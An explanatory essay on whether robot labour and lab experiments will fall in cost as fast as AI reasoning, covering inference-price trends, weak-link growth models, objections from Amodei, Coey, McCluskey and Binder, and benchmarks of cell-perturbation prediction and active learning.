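# Will Robotics and Laboratory Experiments Become as Cheap as Digital Reasoning?

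## Three prices: reasoning, robot labour and experiments

Research in biology, chemistry and materials science requires both reasoning and experiments. Reasoning includes reading, choosing a hypothesis, designing a test and interpreting the result. Experiments are physical procedures that produce a measurement. AI models now do a growing part of the reasoning, and the price of a given amount of it has fallen many times over since 2023. It is much less clear whether robots and experiments will get cheaper too, and the answer affects how far cheap AI can speed up the discovery of drugs and materials.

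A drug screen shows how the two kinds of work fit together. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of 40 compounds kill a certain type of cancer cell. It tests each compound at eight concentrations, since one that kills only at a very high dose is of little use. The 320 tests fit on one plastic plate with 384 small wells. The other 64 wells hold cells for comparison, some untreated and some exposed to a known poison.

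The reasoning consists of choosing the compounds and doses and interpreting the curves at the end. The manual work consists of growing the cells, spreading them over the wells, adding a few millionths of a litre of compound to each, and carrying the plate between instruments. The materials used up in a run, which laboratories call consumables, are the cells, the compounds, the plate, the pipette tips and a reagent that reveals which cells are alive. The run also takes machine time on an incubator, which keeps the cells warm, and a plate reader, which measures the signal from each well. Finally, the cells may need two days to respond to a compound, and neither a better AI model nor a faster robot arm shortens that wait.

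### Four costs behind "cheaper robots"

"Cheap robotic science" can refer to any of four costs. The price of a robot is what the buyer pays for it. The robot-hour cost is the total cost of purchase, maintenance, energy, computing and supervision divided by the hours of useful work, so a cheap robot that is idle most of the week can have a high hourly cost. The cost of an executed experiment also includes design, materials, time on other equipment and repeating failed runs. The cost of a result that holds up is everything the laboratory spent, including on dead ends, divided by the number of findings that survive both repetition and a different kind of test.

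These can move in different directions, as some invented round figures for the drug screen show. A robot costs $50,000 and lasts five years, which is $10,000 a year. Maintenance, energy, computing and a share of a technician's time add $30,000 a year. The robot works 2,000 useful hours a year, so each hour costs $20. One plate needs three robot hours ($60), $350 of materials, $50 of machine time and $40 of design and analysis, for a total of $500. One plate in five fails because of problems such as contaminated cells or a clogged tip, and one completed plate in ten yields a compound whose effect holds up. Suppose a manufacturer then halves the price of the robot, but the cheaper model pipettes slightly less precisely, and one plate in four fails.

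| Quantity (invented figures) | Old robot | Cheaper robot |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the robot | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of a robot-hour | $20.00 | $17.50 |
| Cost of a completed plate, failures included | $625 | $657 |
| Cost of a result that holds up | $6,250 | $6,567 |

Halving the robot's price would have cut the cost of a plate by only 1.5% even if the failure rate had stayed the same, because the robot's purchase price is a small part of that cost. A robot at twice the original price that spoiled only one plate in ten would lower the cost of a completed plate to about $572. A fall in robot prices is therefore weak evidence, by itself, about the cost of discovery. Actual robot prices, measured costs of automated experiments and cost shares will differ from these figures.

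### How fast reasoning has become cheaper

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The list price of any one model tends to stay the same. Savings come when a new, cheaper model can do what only an expensive one could do before, so researchers track the price at a fixed capability. They choose a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it over time.

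Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, using prices up to February 2025. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored higher than GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI fitted a trend through the models in between and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on these questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all benchmarks and score levels, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The median rose to 200 when Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards.

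These prices are per token, but a laboratory needs to know the price of an answer. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they reply, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low, and Epoch AI therefore left them out of the series. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at MIT's FutureTech group multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete the whole benchmark. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's figure partly to this change of unit, partly to a later period that leaves out the first rush of price cuts, and partly to having many more models per benchmark. The rate of decline also depended heavily on the score.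 On the science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same range, "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. It notes that the older per-token series is not ideal evidence, because it omits reasoning models and developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Its example uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them, and in December a newer model needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

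The newest figure is higher, at a 13-fold fall in the price of AI year over year. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI gave it in a newsletter article of 28 September 2026.

In a careful index of AI prices, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a far slower decline of about 40% a year per token, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu adapted the method statistical agencies use to measure computer prices. He estimated one capability number per model from 64 benchmarks, regressed list prices on that number, and tracked the monthly price of constant capability from January 2025 to July 2026. All of the decline came from better models entering at similar prices, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. For the price per completed task, every interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with either a fall or a rise.

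This does not show that tasks have stopped getting cheaper. Zhu measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months. His series cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier that Emberson and Roodman used to estimate that task costs have fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and he states that his data cannot test that estimate. The per-token result is harder to dismiss. Part of the difference is that Zhu averages over the whole market while the others follow the cheapest adequate model, but even the prices of the cheapest capable models in his data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability threshold he used.

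Reasoning that costs $100 today would cost $2 a year later at Epoch AI's older median rate, $10 to $20 on the MIT figures, about $8 on the newest estimate, and $60 if Zhu's per-token rate applied to whole tasks. The estimates of cost per task are the relevant ones for a laboratory that can switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, and they show that cost recently falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. Zhu found that prices were flat in the first half of 2026, which is a reason not to project that rate very far ahead.

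Two other trends are easy to confuse with this one. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, but these rates track product tiers, and the economy models of 2026 differ from those of 2023. The best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that their cost rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and generate more text before they answer. A laboratory that always uses the strongest model may therefore pay more over time.

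### From liquid handlers to general-purpose robots

Laboratories have used machines for manual work for decades, and most of these machines do only one task. A liquid handler draws up set volumes of liquid and dispenses them into wells, so it would do the pipetting in the drug screen. Someone first has to specify every transfer, adjust the suction to how thick the liquid is, and enter the dimensions of the plate. The laboratory pays this set-up cost once per procedure, and a running cost for each additional plate.

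A liquid handler cannot carry its plate to the incubator, so laboratories use robotic arms like those in factories. *AI and automation* (Takahashi, Kuwahara and Takahashi, 2025) describes arms that prepare samples and load and unload furnaces, and a mobile robot that handles vials and operates a range of instruments over long periods. A workcell consists of several instruments linked by an arm or a track, with software to schedule them. Our drug screen could run in one from the first pipetting step to the last reading, as long as someone keeps it stocked with cells and plates.

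The terms "cloud laboratory" and "self-driving laboratory" describe how a laboratory is controlled, and the hardware may well be the same. In a cloud laboratory, such as Emerald Cloud Lab, outside customers operate the instruments remotely. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment based on the last results. For example, if three related compounds killed cancer cells, the software might order a plate of similar compounds overnight without human approval.

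Takahashi and colleagues note that commercial platforms often cost millions of dollars, plus maintenance, repairs and reagents, and that most systems suit only particular reactions, types of chemical or conditions. They add that small research groups can build cheaper equipment themselves using open designs and 3D-printed parts.

General-purpose robots are supposed to remove the inflexibility by using instruments made for people and taking up new procedures without weeks of programming. Much of the hope rests on robot foundation models, large neural networks trained on many robots and tasks to control movement from camera images and instructions. In *Position*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) support such laboratories but acknowledge that they are still far off. They note that most research on robot manipulation uses rigid, opaque objects, whereas a laboratory is full of transparent vessels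 and small volumes of liquid. They sort laboratories into four levels of autonomy. At level 0, machines execute fixed scripts. At level 1, they make small adjustments but need people whenever conditions are new. In a familiar field, a level 2 laboratory would run the whole cycle from plan to analysis as well as a researcher could. A level 3 laboratory would also keep learning and take on unfamiliar tasks. They describe existing automation as largely scripted, brittle and specific to one task.

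### What "as cheaply" can mean

Whether physical work will become available as cheaply as reasoning depends on the sense of "as cheaply", and there are at least three.

Becoming "as cheap as digital reasoning" can mean falling in cost at the same rate. This is a severe standard, since a tenfold decline each year would bring the $625 plate from the example down to 63 cents after three years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that anything physical in scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than anything digital, which amounts to a "no" on a broad version of this reading. But laboratories would still be much better off if the cost of experiments halved every five years, even though experiments would fall further behind reasoning every year.

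"As cheap" can also mean an equally low price. Tokens and cell cultures have no common unit, so each has to be compared with the cost of a person doing the same work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models do tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, at the task length where they succeed half the time. Suppose a technician costs $40 an hour and a robot costs 3% of that, or $1.20. Robot labour would then be as cheap as reasoning in this sense, and the three hours of handwork on the plate would cost $3.60 instead of $60. The experiment would not be as cheap as reasoning, because a run would still cost about $444 instead of $500.

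The remaining sense of "cheap" is cheap enough not to limit science, and no particular price or rate defines it. At $625 a plate, experiments are already this cheap for a group that can afford every plate its scientists think worth running. If AI models start to generate a thousand times as many plausible compounds, even $10 a plate may be too much for the same group. Time can also be a limit, since even a free plate would need two days in the incubator.

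## The argument that physical experiments become the bottleneck

If reasoning keeps getting cheaper and experiments do not, experiments should come to decide what a discovery costs and how long it takes. The argument behind this expectation has four premises:

1. Discoveries about living things and materials require new observations.
2. Observations require equipment, materials and handling.
3. Equipment, materials and handling do not become cheap merely because reasoning does.
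4. Reasoning cannot fully take the place of observation.

If all four are true, experiments set a minimum cost and a minimum time for each discovery. The premises don't determine how high those minimums are. Cheaper reasoning could in principle cut costs by nearly 90% in a field that spends 90% of its money on reasoning, but by at most 20% in a field that spends 20%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much experiments limit progress, and people who accept the whole argument can still expect science to speed up a great deal.

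### Evidence from biology and chemistry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks what would hold science back if intelligence became abundant. He compares the problem to that of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He expects five things to limit them: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

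Some of these limits support the premise that reasoning cannot replace observation. Amodei notes that particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might not help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

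The speed of the physical world may set a minimum duration for a long project that no amount of intelligence can shorten, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. Amodei's five limits do not include the cost of each experiment, which still matters because a laboratory with enough money could run many slow experiments side by side.

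Connor Coley's essay *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026) focuses more on cost and labour. Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, writes that AI has accelerated the design of molecules, and that making and testing them is now the bottleneck. Synthesising a molecule can take months or years, and those that AI models rank highest often perform worse than predicted once made. He calls the distance between a proposal and a tested molecule the "execution gap".

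As a graduate student, Coley helped build a robotic platform that made drug molecules using reactions planned by AI, but it worked only within narrow boundaries. AI-generated recipes leave out much of the detail that a machine needs. Powders stick, some liquids are too thick to handle easily, and some intermediate products are sensitive. Today's best automated laboratories work quickly and reliably, but they can test only the hypotheses that their equipment allows.

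Even a completed experiment can be hard to interpret. Coley's example is A-Lab, an automated laboratory that synthesises inorganic materials. Its developers published their results in 2023. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that they issued a correction in January 2026, revising their claims about how new the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out. The review still accepts A-Lab as evidence that robots, databases and machine learning can work together in one system, but does not accept the original results as a count of new materials.

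In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that sells laboratory automation, describe two central bottlenecks in science. The first is "wet lab" work, the physical handling of chemicals and biological material. The second is intelligence, by which they mean planning experiments and interpreting the data. They expect automation to relieve the first and language models to relieve the second.

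These scientists agree that experiments limit research today, but they do not treat the limit as permanent. Coley suggests that if engineers close the execution gap, requesting an experiment might feel much like requesting a long simulation, although it would need more capital. Their testimony is good evidence that observation takes equipment, materials and handling, but weaker evidence that these will stay expensive.

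### What free reasoning would save

Suppose a laboratory spends *C* on each experiment, and one task accounts for a share *s* of that cost. If the task becomes free and nothing else changes, each experiment costs (1 − *s*) × *C*, so the same budget pays for 1/(1 − *s*) times as many experiments.

Take an invented experiment that costs $1,000:

| Cost (invented figures) | Today | Free reasoning | Free reasoning and handwork |
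|---|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | $200 (20%) | $0 | $0 |
| Handwork | $400 (40%) | $400 (50%) | $0 |
| Materials | $300 (30%) | $300 (37.5%) | $300 (75%) |
| Equipment | $100 (10%) | $100 (12.5%) | $100 (25%) |
| Total | $1,000 | $800 | $400 |

Reasoning makes up 20% of the original cost, so making it free gives a gain factor of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. Making handwork free as well removes 60% of the original cost and raises the factor to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Even with perfect, free robots and scientists, the laboratory would still pay $400 for materials and equipment.

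How fast reasoning gets cheaper makes little difference here. A tenfold fall in its price lowers the total from $1,000 to $820, and a second lowers it only to $802. If the price kept falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, as recent estimates of cost per task suggest, the laboratory would get nearly all of the possible saving within two years.

As one cost falls, each remaining cost becomes a larger share of the total. A robot that did the handwork for free would save $400, which is 40% of the cost of an experiment today and 50% of the cost once reasoning is free.

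Something similar has happened in cell-free protein synthesis, a method that makes proteins in a tube using DNA and lysate, the contents of broken-open cells. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the best recipe published by another group, Olsen and colleagues, who had set out to reduce the cost of everything except the lysate and DNA. They reduced it so far that, with their recipe, the other ingredients make up only $60 of the $698 it costs to produce a gram of protein. Making those ingredients free would save at most another 9%.

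Automation can also shift costs towards materials. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that suppliers often price standard kits for laboratories that work at human speed. A robotic laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, and at that scale the cost of reagents limits how many it can run.

### Why the scarce task takes a growing share

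The formula assumes that the laboratory keeps using the same mix of inputs. But when reasoning is cheap, the laboratory has a reason to use more of it and less of everything else. For example, it might analyse every image of its cells in great detail so that it needs fewer plates.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, often written as σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio between two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are always used in the same proportions. At one, extra use of the cheaper input offsets its lower price, so its share of spending stays the same. Below one, use of the cheaper input grows too slowly to offset its lower price, so a growing share of spending goes to the scarce input.

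Suppose reasoning starts at 20% of the laboratory's spending, as in the example, and its price falls by a factor of 100. With an elasticity of 0.3, the laboratory uses about four times as much reasoning relative to everything else. Spending on reasoning then falls by a factor of about 25 relative to other spending, to about 1% of the total. With an elasticity of 2, the laboratory would use 10,000 times as much reasoning relative to everything else, and reasoning would make up 96% of its spending.

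The argument assumes that reasoning cannot fully replace observation, which means the elasticity of substitution between reasoning and experiments is below one. Experiments are then a weak link, because no amount of reasoning can fully make up for a shortage of them. If the elasticity were one or higher, unlimited reasoning could in theory produce unlimited discoveries from a fixed number of experiments.

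In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks across the whole economy, based on estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A review of many such estimates supports an average of 0.3, while two recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds for their purpose, because the estimates include the effect of firms automating further tasks.

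Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip has 50 million times as many transistors today as in the 1970s, but the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell so much that its share of income dropped despite an enormous increase in use, as an elasticity below one predicts.

This is a useful precedent for cheap reasoning, but it describes the whole economy, and none of these figures measures how far a laboratory can substitute thinking for experiments. That elasticity may well differ between fields and could be higher where good simulations exist.

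### A growth model built on weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past US growth came from automation, and what this implies for AI. In their model, production requires a fixed range of tasks, each of which can be done by a person or a machine. A firm switches to the machine once it is cheaper. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do.

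Jones and Tonetti apply the model to official production data for US private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did about 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

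Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Total factor productivity growth is the part of growth that more capital and labour do not explain. The tasks left to people would have been weak links, holding back growth even as the machines improved.

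The historical results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and its figures have changed. The abstract of the February version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a gap of 5 points or more across all sectors, compared with 3 in the 29 March draft, which defines the gap slightly differently. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

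Jones and Tonetti calculate in the paper that GDP would rise by only 18% if AI took over all cognitive tasks, which they put at a third of GDP, and did them with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

Their gain factor is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). It equals the simple formula when σ is 0.5 and is smaller for lower values, because they assume that the people and machines working on other tasks stay on those tasks. A laboratory that no longer pays for reasoning can spend the money on more experiments, which multiplies the gain by another 1/(1 − *s*). In the $1,000 example with an elasticity of 0.3, the two effects together give a factor of about 1.38. With this limited substitution, an equally good result would cost about $727, not much less than the $800 it would cost under a fixed recipe.

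To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model with two sets of assumptions:

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Machines everywhere improve as they have in private business since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. For about 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task.
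- **AI breaks with the past.** Machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, but the slow approach to it is informative. Even when every machine in the model improves at the pace of the computer industry, weak links delay explosive income growth for decades.

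The model supports the bottleneck argument only by analogy. Its weak links are tasks that people do, such as laboratory handwork. It does not separately represent a scarce reagent or the two days that cells need to respond to a drug. It also does not specify which research task will be scarce. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of what people must still do, but that is a reasoning task.

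### Objections about the need for new observations

Amodei accepts that experiments limit research but still expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, because many discoveries are delayed by the lack of an idea. He estimates that major discoveries, which occur about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of them are new methods for measuring or altering living systems. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments.

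Amodei also notes that many of these discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used to edit genes. In such cases the crucial observation already existed, so the premise that discovery requires new observations is too strong. However, Amodei picked his examples from famous successes, and he presents the tenfold acceleration as a guess. CRISPR also needed years of further improvement in accuracy and targeting before it could be safe for patients.

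Under the weak-link formula, free reasoning lets the laboratory in the $1,000 example afford 1.25 times as many experiments. To make ten times as many discoveries, as Amodei forecasts, the laboratory would need to use only an eighth as many experiments per discovery if its budget stayed the same. Better hypotheses, simulations and new methods of measurement would have to provide that reduction. Amodei doubts that AI could compress a century of progress into one year, because researchers would still have to repeat experiments a certain number of times and wait for each result.

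Amodei also thinks intelligence will increasingly find ways around the limits, for example by developing tests on cells to replace tests on animals. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. This is a fair reason to treat Amodei's upper limit as uncertain, but the reader doesn't estimate how many experiments AI could make unnecessary.

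In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. Their model has one parameter for how much new knowledge additional research spending produces, and another for how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. Jones and Tonetti take both from earlier research and keep them constant. Coey argues that AI could raise both, even without robots, because it helps scientists combine earlier work and choose more promising hypotheses. Coey concedes that the evidence so far is anecdotal.

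### Objections about the cost of physical work

Coey's other objections are to the premise that cheap reasoning does not by itself make physical work cheap. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks, but in a real economy, companies have strong incentives to direct research at whatever is holding up production. If laboratories spent nearly all their money on materials and handwork, a supplier who could make either cheaper would have eager customers.

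Experiments can also become cheaper without robots. Olsen and colleagues lowered the cost of protein synthesis by changing the recipe, and Smith and colleagues had an AI model search for cheaper recipes. Reasoning can thus lower the price of experiments indirectly, if someone applies it to the problem. How much it can lower the price depends on the material. A new recipe can replace an expensive ingredient, but it may not be able to replace the cells that a researcher wants to study.

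Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task alone. If people and AI do bottleneck tasks together, better AI makes the people more productive. A technician whose AI assistant detects a contaminated plate early will waste fewer materials, which also requires no robot. His proposal to add "digital workers" to the model is less helpful for a laboratory, because they could take over its computer work but would need robots to do any pipetting. Coey has not modeled any of these ideas himself, and he acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than modeling them.

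Peter McCluskey's objection assumes that robots will work. In July 2026, on his blog Bayesian Investor, he disputed Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the set of tasks is fixed and their expectation that machines will take over the remaining ones slowly. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario of the later draft he was responding to, but McCluskey expects at least 30% by then. He believes that AI became capable of general-purpose learning about a decade ago, and that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, hardly reflect this.

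McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, and he thinks this explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. His main evidence is the research organisation METR's measurements showing that AI models can complete longer and longer tasks. But METR measures tasks done on a computer, and the dispute is about whether the trend extends to physical work. McCluskey also expects some weak links, such as energy, to remain after 2030, so materials could still limit experiments even if he is right.

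Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a few tasks only people can do would not hold back growth for long. Binder assumes that an AI capable of all human cognitive work could also operate robots. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it. In an economy with 100 workers spread evenly over the 20 tasks, this would raise the number on the remaining task from five to 100, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

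The weak-link formula gives the same answer, since the gain factor 1/(1 − *s*) is 20 when *s* is 95%. Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of 0.3 gives a factor of only about 3.6, because it does not count freed workers moving to the remaining task. Binder assumes that they do move, which is more realistic over a few years for work that people can learn. His point therefore fits the theory of weak links, and shows that weak links restrict output much less when machines do 95% of the work than when machines do 20%.

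A laboratory could benefit in the same way if handwork were its only remaining limit, because it could assign all its technicians to the one step its robots could not do. But reassigning technicians does not supply reagents or make cells grow faster. A twentyfold fall in cost would bring the $1,000 experiment down to $50, but the materials alone cost $300. Binder answers that an automated economy could produce all of its own inputs, which would require capable robots in mines, chemical plants and factories as well as laboratories.

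## How many experiments better reasoning can save, and how long the rest take

The argument that experiments limit discovery holds only if reasoning cannot fully replace them. Reasoning can partly replace them in three ways. A model might predict an experiment's result, so that nobody needs to run it. It might choose more informative experiments, so that a laboratory needs fewer of them. Or it might find something new in existing measurements.

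### Predicting results without a test

Prediction has succeeded most clearly with protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind said in 2020 that it had trained the second version on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* traces AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised data, which took decades to collect. Prediction could replace later experiments because so many earlier experiments had answered the same kind of question.

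Biologists would like to do the same for cells. When they change the activity of one gene, many others may respond, and the pattern of responses gives clues about what the gene does and whether a drug aimed at it might help. They call such a change, or treatment with a drug, a perturbation. Nobody can test every combination of perturbation and cell type. *Digital twins in healthcare* describes one public collection, LINCS, that covers 71 cell lines and more than 25,000 perturbations. Laboratories have run only about 10% of the 1.75 million possible experiments, so a reliable model could predict many results that nobody has measured.

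Several groups have built such models by training large neural networks on gene activity in millions of single cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models. The data came from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the cells' response to the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze's team repeated this five times, with a different random split of the pairs each time.

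The baseline was a deliberately crude rule that adds the effects of the two single genes. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and gene B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts that the pair raises it by 1.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs.

The additive rule is useless for finding pairs of genes that have a surprising effect together, which are the cases a laboratory would most want predicted. The full dataset contained 5,035 such effects among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change.

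In a further test, the models had to predict the effects of perturbing genes they had never seen perturbed. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that always predicts the average response to the perturbations in the training data. Only a linear model trained on perturbation experiments in another cell line consistently outperformed the rest. Training on millions of unperturbed cells added little. This suggests that better predictions of perturbations will require more perturbation experiments, at least at first.

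Other researchers have found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia, at Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025) that their own simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* (2025) found that three established models performed about as well as simple averages on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (July 2026) extends the result to a different task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on other groups.

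In the most recent comparisons, the simplest baselines do less well than before, but the most complex models still don't come first. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on six datasets, each with between 86 and 2,393 perturbed genes. The best overall was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, given a public catalogue of known gene functions. A random forest also came second, using representations from scFoundation, one of the large pretrained models. So the pretraining captures something useful, even if a simple predictor makes better use of it.

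*How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) also covers the reverse task of working out from a cell's response which gene someone altered. Three older models placed the right gene among their top ten guesses in 1% to 6% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. The comparison is a little unfair because other researchers had adapted these models to a task they were not built for.

In the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, an open competition, entrants received measurements of how cells responded to changes in 150 genes and had to predict the responses to changes in 100 others, according to BiopharmaTrend. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. The Arc Institute, which organised the competition, concluded in its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that the models did not yet consistently outperform simple baselines. Turbine, one of the entrants, describes in *How did we get a regression model to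 the top* (2025) how a type of regression first published in 1970 led the table for a while and finished 15th.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how to read these results, because the ranking of methods depends on the measure. Panagopoulos and colleagues found that, on one common measure, the winning method changed in 86.7% of comparisons when they scored thousands of genes instead of 50, partly because of a statistical artefact that makes tiny predicted effects look significant. *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects* presents a model that beats its rivals on all six datasets, but on a measure that the model's developers proposed. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* surveys the benchmarks and concludes that "the jury is still out". Most of the comparisons also use a handful of laboratory cell lines, many of them from cancers,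 and the models might do better or worse in other cells.

The evidence shows that a laboratory can't yet replace its perturbation experiments with a model's predictions. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder and more useful task. Entrants receive no training set and must predict responses in six cell lines, using models that were not trained on perturbation data from those lines. A strong result there would be a good reason to revise this judgement.

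Prediction already seems to save more work where the question is closer to protein structure. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of Arc Institute, writes in *Arc Discoveries* that its antibody-design model Germinal has success rates of up to 22%, so a laboratory might screen a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. If every design had a 22% chance of working, 20 designs would contain at least one success more than 99% of the time. However, 22% is the highest rate reported, Collison has an interest in the result, and the laboratory still has to make and test the few dozen candidates.

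### Choosing more informative tests

A model that cannot predict results accurately enough to replace an experiment may still be accurate enough to choose which experiment to run next. Active learning, which most self-driving laboratories use in some form, is based on this idea. Suppose a chemist wants to find which of 400 combinations of temperature and acidity gives the highest yield from a reaction.

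1. The laboratory runs a few experiments spread across the whole range, say eight.
2. Software fits a statistical model to the results. For every untested combination, the model gives a predicted yield and an uncertainty.
3. The software scores each combination. One simple rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction. A combination with a predicted yield of 70%, give or take 2, scores 72, and one with 65%, give or take 10, scores 75. The laboratory tests the combination that scores 75, because it might turn out much better than expected.
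4. The result goes back into the model. If the yield is only 58%, the model lowers its predictions for similar conditions and becomes more certain about them.
5. The laboratory repeats steps 2 to 4 until the yield is good enough or the budget runs out.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a more general rule for step 3, in which the laboratory picks the experiment with the highest score:

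score = expected value + *η* × information − *λ* × cost − *κ* × risk

The expected value is how useful the result itself is likely to be, for example because it gives a high yield. Information is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the system. The three Greek letters are weights. If *η* is zero, the laboratory never explores and may get stuck on the first decent recipe. Setting *λ* to zero makes it order expensive experiments as readily as cheap ones. Cheap reasoning lets the software score far more candidates with better models, but it doesn't remove the cost of running the chosen experiment.

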